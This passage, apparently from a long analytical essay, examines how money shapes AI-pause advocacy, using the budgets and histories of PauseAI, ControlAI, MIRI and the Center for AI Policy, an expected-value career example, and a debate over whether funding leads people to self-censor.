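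Halt groups' main task may be to make AI a higher priority for the public rather than to change opinion. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, cites polling in which large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but argues that people do not yet treat it as one of their most important issues. PauseAI has heard the same from politicians. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at the Brussels conference but asked for more public support. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia met a politician's adviser who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

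The most relevant evidence may be about whether protest draws attention to an issue. Wasow found that nonviolent protest increased news coverage of civil rights and the number of speeches about it in Congress. The BBC and *MIT Technology Review* covered PauseAI's London march, and newspapers have since used pictures of its placards to illustrate stories about public worry over AI. It is unknown whether this has made the issue a higher priority for anyone, because alarming news about AI has been raising concern at the same time.

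Popular pressure may not be necessary, since Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments restricted human cloning without a strong movement behind them. They think AI is different because companies and states have so much more to gain by continuing to develop it. That seems right, but it also means that a movement to halt AI would have to be much stronger than most.

### Could these groups use ten times as much?

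Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI Global build a large and effective movement in under two years. He treats whether such a movement would save anyone as a separate question. Ten times the group's average spending would be about $2 million a year, which is between its middle and top budgets. The $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round would cover the middle budget for a year and a half, so it will soon provide a partial test of his prediction.

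Some evidence suggests that PauseAI could put the money to use. People are already volunteering faster than it can take them in, which suggests that it lacks organisers more than recruits. It plans to have each organiser train others, and there are signs that this is happening. About 80 people attended a training conference in Brussels, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, and it has started ten local groups since December 2025. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes an attendee who came away more supportive of PauseAI and impressed by volunteers who kept following up with their representatives, though people who attend such events are likely to be sympathetic already.

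Other signs are less encouraging. Groups have closed when one or two volunteers moved away or got busy. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances against AI. Faster growth could turn PauseAI into a general anti-AI movement, which its leaders say they want to avoid. They can stop a chapter from using the name, but that would not restore its members' original purpose.

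If PauseAI US's budget grew tenfold, from $440,000 to $4.4 million, its lobbying could not grow as much. Assuming it has made the 501(h) election described earlier, its legal limit on lobbying spending would rise only about fourfold, from $88,000 to $370,000, and the rest of the budget would have to go on protests, training and public education. The group of three people would also have to hire and manage perhaps twenty more, which young organisations often do badly.

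ControlAI would instead run out of lawmakers to brief. Its Canadian employee has about 290 left. At his present pace he would finish in about three years, and ten people working at that pace would finish in under four months, assuming that everyone agreed to a meeting. After that, extra money would have to pay for repeat visits, drafting bills or work in other countries. ControlAI could probably spend ten times as much across many parliaments, but its Canadian results are a poor guide to what it would achieve in Washington, where AI companies may be lobbying the same lawmakers.

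A funder could learn a lot by paying in stages. For PauseAI Global, the useful measures would be how many new volunteers are still active after six months, how many chapters cover their own costs, and whether spending per active member rises as the group grows. These figures would be more informative than anything in the table above if someone outside the group collected them.

PauseAI chapters could also test whether their campaigns persuade politicians. Each chapter keeps its own list of target politicians in Activoice. It could choose half of the list at random, ask supporters to write only to those politicians, and later compare how many in each half had publicly backed a proposal. With 100 legislators in each half, a difference of 12 percentage points, like the one in Michigan, would be just about large enough to distinguish from chance. The test would cost little beyond the campaign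 itself, though organisers may be reluctant to leave out half of their targets if they believe time is short.

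## How does the supply of money decide which plans a pessimist can pursue?

A pessimist can pursue at least four plans: campaigning for a halt, inside-lab work, alignment research outside the AI companies, and enhancement. Inside-lab work means taking a job at an AI company to make its systems or decisions safer. Enhancement means raising human intelligence by biological means so that people are better able to solve alignment. AI companies pay their own staff, so an inside-lab worker only has to get hired, while the other three plans usually need a donor or an investor.

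### What each plan gets

| Plan | Who pays | Recent amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Halt advocacy | Individual donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | About $18m in known gifts since December 2025, $16.3m of it for MIRI |
| Inside-lab work | AI companies | Often several hundred thousand dollars a year per person, plus shares |
| Enhancement | SFF and venture capital | $667,000 for Ovelle Bio; about $30m for Preventive |
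| Independent alignment research | Coefficient Giving, SFF and others | $160m for Resolution; about $200,000 for one researcher |

Halt advocacy has far more money than it had a year ago, mainly because of one gift. Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That gift, MIRI's other recent donations, and SFF's 2026 grants to groups advocating a halt total $18 million. This total leaves out small gifts to PauseAI's chapters, the Future of Life Institute's own campaign, and whatever ControlAI receives.

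Money rarely stops a qualified pessimist from choosing to work inside an AI lab. The Anthropic employees who joined its share donation programme have pledged nearly $9 million each on average, which excludes what they plan to keep. The drawback is that the company decides what its safety staff work on.

Alignment researchers can get money without the backing of an organisation. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor, and in 2026 it recommended another $207,000 for Payor's work. Neither year's list includes an individual who campaigns for a halt. A campaigner who wants the fund's money probably has to join a group or found one.

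Human enhancement has the least money from donors who care about AI. Ovelle Bio is trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, which could eventually let parents choose among many more embryos. SFF lists no grant to it in 2026. Investors who don't care about alignment may still fund this kind of work, because fertility clinics would buy the technology. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced about $30 million in 2025 for research on editing embryos' genes to prevent inherited disease. A pessimist who joins such a company gets a salary, but its investors want a medical product, not better alignment researchers.

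Enhancement is also slow, since a child born in 2030 could hardly start work on alignment before 2050. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, according to MIRI (2024). They would rather people enhance themselves first, for instance by copying minds onto computers.

A reader of their post asked whether extra effort should go to enhancement instead of a pause. Another replied that serious enhancement was decades away and extremely dangerous AI probably only a few years away. The first reader's best argument was that enhancement researchers should start building their field early so they could use a pause that might not last. On that view, enhancement depends on a halt, and a donor who funds only enhancement is betting that AI will develop slowly.

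### Lab job or halt group?

Suppose Mara, a pessimist with a job offer from an AI company, thinks a year of paid halt work would do three times as much good as a year at the company. She estimates a 20% chance that a donor will fund her, and if she turns the company down and gets no funding, she achieves nothing. If a year at the company is worth 1, trying for halt work has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. She therefore takes the company job, although she thinks paid halt work would do more good.

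The two options are equal when her chance of funding is one in three, because a third of 3 is 1. If her chance is higher, she should choose halt work. One new donor could therefore change her choice of career by raising that chance, even if her beliefs about AI stay the same.

The result is sensitive to details that the example leaves out:

| Change to the example | Trying for halt work | Lab job |
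|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1 |
| The company keeps her offer open | 1.4 | 1 |
| The lab job also does harm worth 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| She volunteers one extra day a week while at the company | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| She has savings for one year (totals over five years) | 5.4 | 5 |

Whether Mara can keep her job offer while applying for a grant matters most. If she can still join the company when donors refuse, trying for halt work is worth 0.6 plus an 80% chance of 1, or 1.4. Even if she lost almost half the value of the lab job by waiting, she should still apply. The original sum better fits someone who has to resign to start a group than someone who can apply while holding an offer.

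Savings let her start without anyone's permission. One year of unpaid halt work is worth 3, and a 20% chance of four more funded years adds 2.4. The total, 5.4, is slightly more than the value of five years at the company. A year of results might also improve her chance of funding. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global worked unpaid for two years, which few people can afford.

Pessimists disagree a lot about how much harm lab work does. A safety researcher may make a company's products more useful, or help it recruit and reassure regulators. If Mara thinks this harm outweighs the benefits, she should turn down the lab job even if she has no chance of a grant.

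Volunteering strengthens the case for Mara to take the lab job, provided her employer tolerates it and her spare hours are as productive as paid ones. So does donating. If she could use part of her salary to employ a campaigner as good as herself, who would otherwise go unpaid, the lab job would be worth 1 + 3 = 4. But this requires a suitable campaigner who is looking for work.

Decisions like Mara's also affect which applications funders receive. Suppose ten people share her opinions and a donor can fund two. If all ten assume that the others will apply, each expects a 20% chance of a grant and takes a lab job instead. The donor receives no applications and may conclude that nobody good wants to do halt work. If the ten knew one another's plans, six would apply, because two grants among six people would give each a one-in-three chance.

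### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

At the Center for AI Policy, the Washington group whose funders worried that advocacy might backfire, people had already taken the risky job when the money stopped. The group launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and it already described itself as short of funds when it launched.

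The Center's beliefs were close to those of the halt groups, but it asked for less. Its founders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. Its model law would have required developers of the most advanced systems to submit to audits and let a small government office block a system whose audit was inadequate. In May 2025 its director, Green-Lowe, wrote that the Center was not advocating a pause, though he wanted the government to be able to impose one.

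Money was easy to raise in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting a new employee took him about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for a year took about one hour. SFF recommended $288,000 that year, which would have covered about two months of the Center's later costs. By January 2025 the Center had ten staff.

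The Center's funding then fell by more than half. Green-Lowe tried and failed to raise money from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the blogger Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. MIRI, which had just begun its own campaign for a halt, also gave nothing. According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered a specific criticism of the Center's work. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding.

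When Green-Lowe appealed to the public in May 2025, the Center needed at least $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left. He saw no useful way to shrink the organisation. Its two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and relied on colleagues to write policy and organise supporters. He had tried offering lower salaries in 2024, but the people who applied had "serious and obvious problems".

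He still had five possible sources of money, all of them slow or doubtful. The Future of Life Institute would not announce its grants until June. SFF would probably not pay until September or October, and it had said it would limit its funding for 501(c)(4) groups like the Center. A private donor's gift depended on a new charity that was waiting for the tax authority's approval. Talks with another foundation had barely begun, and an appeal on Manifund was competing with dozens of others. Six months of reserves, or about $800,000, would have given the Center time to hear from most of them.

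A public appeal that late was also awkward for small donors. Anyone who gave $1,000 could not know whether others would give enough to keep the organisation open. The Center's donors got no tax deduction either.

The Center for AI Policy stopped most operations in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve to comment confidentially on bills and support a network of volunteers. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

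In a closing account, a former employee blamed both the Center's mistakes and the way the field spends its money. The former employee repeated Green-Lowe's estimate, also given in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that AI governance had three times as many staff in research as in advocacy, but suggested that five to one was more realistic. The former employee was 90% confident that direct advocacy got between 1% and 15% of AI safety spending. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, which would be around $20 million a year.

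Even if those estimates are right, they do not explain why the Center closed. Funders might have wanted more advocacy but preferred another organisation. Funding was easy to get in 2024, which may also have encouraged the Center's overhasty hiring. If so, donors helped the Center grow too fast, then stopped funding it when the results disappointed them. This is a guess, because the donors have not published their reasons.

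The closure is the clearest example of how little warning a group may get. Ten people lost the chance to pursue their plan within months of completing their team, although none had changed their mind about it.

### MIRI changes course on its savings

MIRI changed its plans more than the Center ever attempted to, but it already had the money. In 2017 it had begun a new programme of alignment research that relied more on engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI scaled back and spent the next two years looking for something better.

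Several events in 2023 persuaded MIRI's leaders to try policy work and public campaigning. GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, attended a Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still considered policy work and campaigning "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

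One person at MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. They would have aimed technical arguments at government advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies, and expected little from regulation over the next one to three years.

No funder had to approve the change. MIRI's savings came largely from 2021, when it received two large gifts of cryptocurrency. It sold the larger one for $15.6 million. According to *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the anonymous donor let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million of it in each of the next four years and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. The announcement mentions no limits on what MIRI could spend the money on. The donor gave to a research institute, and the gift later paid for a campaign that MIRI had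 not yet thought of when it received the money.

The figures below come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research | $3.2m | $1.8m |
| Spending on outreach | $1.8m | $3.8m |
| Total spending, including management | $6.5m | $7.7m |
| Contributions and grants received | $0.6m | $2.3m |
| Investment income | $1.4m | $1.8m |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $15.2m | $12.4m |

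MIRI's spending on outreach overtook its spending on research in 2025, the year it published its book. Advertising alone rose from $250 to $350,000. These figures probably understate MIRI's shift toward advocating a halt, because it counts most of its governance work, such as drafting an international agreement, as research.

In 2024, MIRI earned more than twice as much from its investments as it received in contributions and grants, which covered only 9% of its spending. Its net assets fell by about $7.3 million over the two years, enough to run the Center for AI Policy for more than four years.

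At the end of 2024, MIRI had about $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). It had not held a fundraiser since 2019 and did not know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research would support a campaign. If few did, it would have to scale back its ambitions. Even MIRI would eventually need its donors' support, but its reserves gave it time to hire staff and publish a book first.

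In December 2025, MIRI asked for $6 million, which would have given it two years of reserves at its planned budget of $8 million a year (MIRI, 2025). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF matched $1.6 million of that. The total of $3.4 million was MIRI's best fundraising result ever, but little more than half of its target. Nearly a third of the donors' money arrived on the last day. 155 of the donors had given before, and they supplied 62% of the donors' money, so many of MIRI's old supporters accepted the new plan, though some presumably did not.

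Two large gifts then more than covered the shortfall. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. The donor is probably the Ethereum investor whom MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists for that year. Moskovitz's $10 million came shortly afterwards. MIRI had expected to end 2025 with about $10 million if it received no donations. The fundraiser and the two gifts would bring that to roughly $26 million, or more than three years of its planned spending.

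Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is the largest known to any group whose main demand at the time was a halt, and about three times what SFF has recommended for halt groups since 2023. It is also better evidence of his own views than his $480,000 for PauseAI Global, because he gave to MIRI directly, while SFF's recommenders may have chosen the PauseAI Global grant. MIRI has not published his reasons. Less than two years earlier, Good Ventures had withdrawn from the rationality community, including MIRI, so he has either changed his mind about the organisation or decided that its new work is worth the trouble.

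MIRI's fundraising is hard for others to copy. It had 25 years to find donors, some of whom became rich when cryptocurrency prices rose. The average donor to its 2025 fundraiser gave about $5,150. Just over 300 donors giving that much could have funded the Center for AI Policy for a year, but the Center was less than two years old when it needed them.

Despite its savings, MIRI can lobby only within limits because it is a 501(c)(3), so it works with organisations that can lobby more freely. Those organisations have to raise their own money.

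### Do people hide their views to keep their funding?

Money could also affect what pessimists are willing to say. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, had long argued in public against building more powerful systems. In a 2023 forum post, he and Gabe accused many people in AI safety of privately wanting to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence while publicly supporting something milder.

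According to Leahy and Gabe, people avoided asking for a stop because they thought it was infeasible and that asking would damage their credibility on feasible measures. Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain. They said it also hurt people who asked for a stop, because politicians could reply that most safety experts disagreed. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, the conditional promises that Holden Karnofsky also favoured.

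They described the motive as influence over AI companies and politicians, more than grants. But they thought leaders and funders set an example that everyone below them followed, and they wanted Open Philanthropy to say publicly that progress should stop. A commenter made the link to money explicit by adapting the old remark about a man whose salary depends on not understanding something. In the commenter's version, the man's salary or status depends on not saying it.

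Leahy and Gabe did not name the people who had confided in them, so nobody else can check how common the behaviour was. The most popular reply objected to the word "lying". Its writer pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 may honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to succeed. That is dishonest only if the campaigner also misstates their preference.

Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams actually believed that all progress should stop. If they did not, pressing them to say so would lead to false accusations. A third reader, who worked in animal advocacy, thought that successful movements had always needed people willing to compromise.

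The best reply came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose organisation had helped to develop responsible scaling policies. Leahy and Gabe had written that "the loudest silence" was from him, and he published his opinion on the day of their post. If the world were united on reducing catastrophic risk, he wrote, a long, global and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk significantly further. He did not advocate one because the world was not united, and he thought a pause only in the West might do as much harm as good. Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, took much the same position in his 2023 essay.

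These statements disprove the claim that such people would not put their views in writing, but they do not answer the complaint that people put the milder proposal first. Both men expressed support for a pause in essays that mainly defended responsible scaling policies, so a busy legislator would probably have heard only about the policies.

One commenter who did not share Leahy's position thought the heads of AI companies gave Leahy better evidence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator quoted Sam Altman's old statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When pressed on his worst fear, he spoke of significant harm to the world and did not mention extinction. The commenter also noted that Dario Amodei had put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10% to 25% on a podcast but left that estimate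 out of his Senate testimony. Both men were running companies, though, and did not depend on grants.

Some people plausibly kept quiet to protect their influence, but there is much less evidence that they did so to protect their grants. A grantee who never mentions a halt is self-censoring only if they are afraid of the funder. They may instead have come to agree with the funder after years in the same circles, or have received the grant because they already agreed.

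The histories of these two organisations do not settle the matter. MIRI became more outspoken after its Open Philanthropy grants had ended, which fits the accusation. But Yudkowsky was already calling the situation "incredibly grim" in late 2021, when the last of those grants was probably still paying for some of MIRI's work. The Center for AI Policy revised its model law in April 2025 to rely more on private auditors, and Green-Lowe said openly that he wanted to make it friendlier to Republicans. Lobbying groups may soften their demands to appeal to legislators even when their donors would prefer them not to.

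The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter asking for a slowdown depended on those companies for their salaries. So financial dependence does not always keep people quiet, at least when many speak at once.

Donors who want a halt could also distort what people say. An employee of PauseAI or MIRI who began to doubt that a halt was possible would have a financial reason to keep quiet.

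An anonymous survey could measure the effect by asking staff at grant-funded organisations whether they favoured a halt, whether they had said so publicly, and who paid them. If those who depended on Coefficient Giving hid their support much more often than people with similar opinions and jobs but other funders, that would be evidence for the accusation.

### Does money follow good applicants?

Funders might say instead that halt groups receive little because few strong people have asked for money, and that grants arrive once they do. The Center for AI Policy's experience in 2024 supports this, since money was available but Green-Lowe had difficulty finding people to hire. The center's former employee reported that some in the field thought the real shortage was of skilled advocates whom funders could trust.

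Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, got its $160 million within six weeks of the first conversation, and few would-be founders can offer a funder such a well-known leader. PauseAI Global received its first large grant a few months after its current leaders took over. A bigger SFF budget alone might not have helped PauseAI or ControlAI in 2024 and 2025, since neither was on SFF's lists of applicants that narrowly missed funding.

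There is also evidence that money is the constraint. PauseAI Global gets more applications from volunteers than it can handle. In late 2025 MIRI was unsure whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, and said a lack of funds was part of the reason. In a roundup of grassroots groups, Gates asked for volunteers as well as money, which suggests that many groups are short of both.

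Research groups can be short of money too. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to study subjects such as coups carried out with AI. Forethought had strong candidates in its current hiring round, but expected that a lack of money might keep it from hiring as many researchers as it wanted. A campaigner who goes unfunded therefore cannot assume the reason is that a donor objects to halting AI.

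Talent and money also affect each other over time. According to the Center's former employee, more than ten programmes were training people for AI safety research in 2025, but none was training them to go directly into advocacy. Donors pay for most such training, so a funder who spends nothing until better applicants appear could wait a long time. If halt groups have few experienced applicants today, one reason may be that nobody paid to train them five years ago.

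Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations.

- **Rejected applicants.** Funders could publish how many halt groups applied and how their evaluators scored them, without naming anyone. If halt groups were refused with scores that won grants for research groups, the funders were applying a higher standard. If their scores were lower, independent judges with campaigning experience could check whether the scores were fair.
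- **An announced fund.** A donor could promise $5 million for halt work, publish the criteria and give people a year to prepare. If good applications were scarce at first and became common by the second round, the prospect of money would have drawn people in. If they stayed scarce, the shortage would be of talent.
- **MIRI's hiring.** MIRI now has money that it did not expect. If it quickly fills its new posts with people it rates highly, lack of money was holding it back. If the posts stay empty for a year, the funders' explanation looks better.

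MIRI's hiring will be the easiest to observe, but it is an unusually favourable case because MIRI is famous in the field and can offer several years of secure work. A new group with three months of money might fail to attract the same applicants, and its lack of reserves would then look like a shortage of talent.
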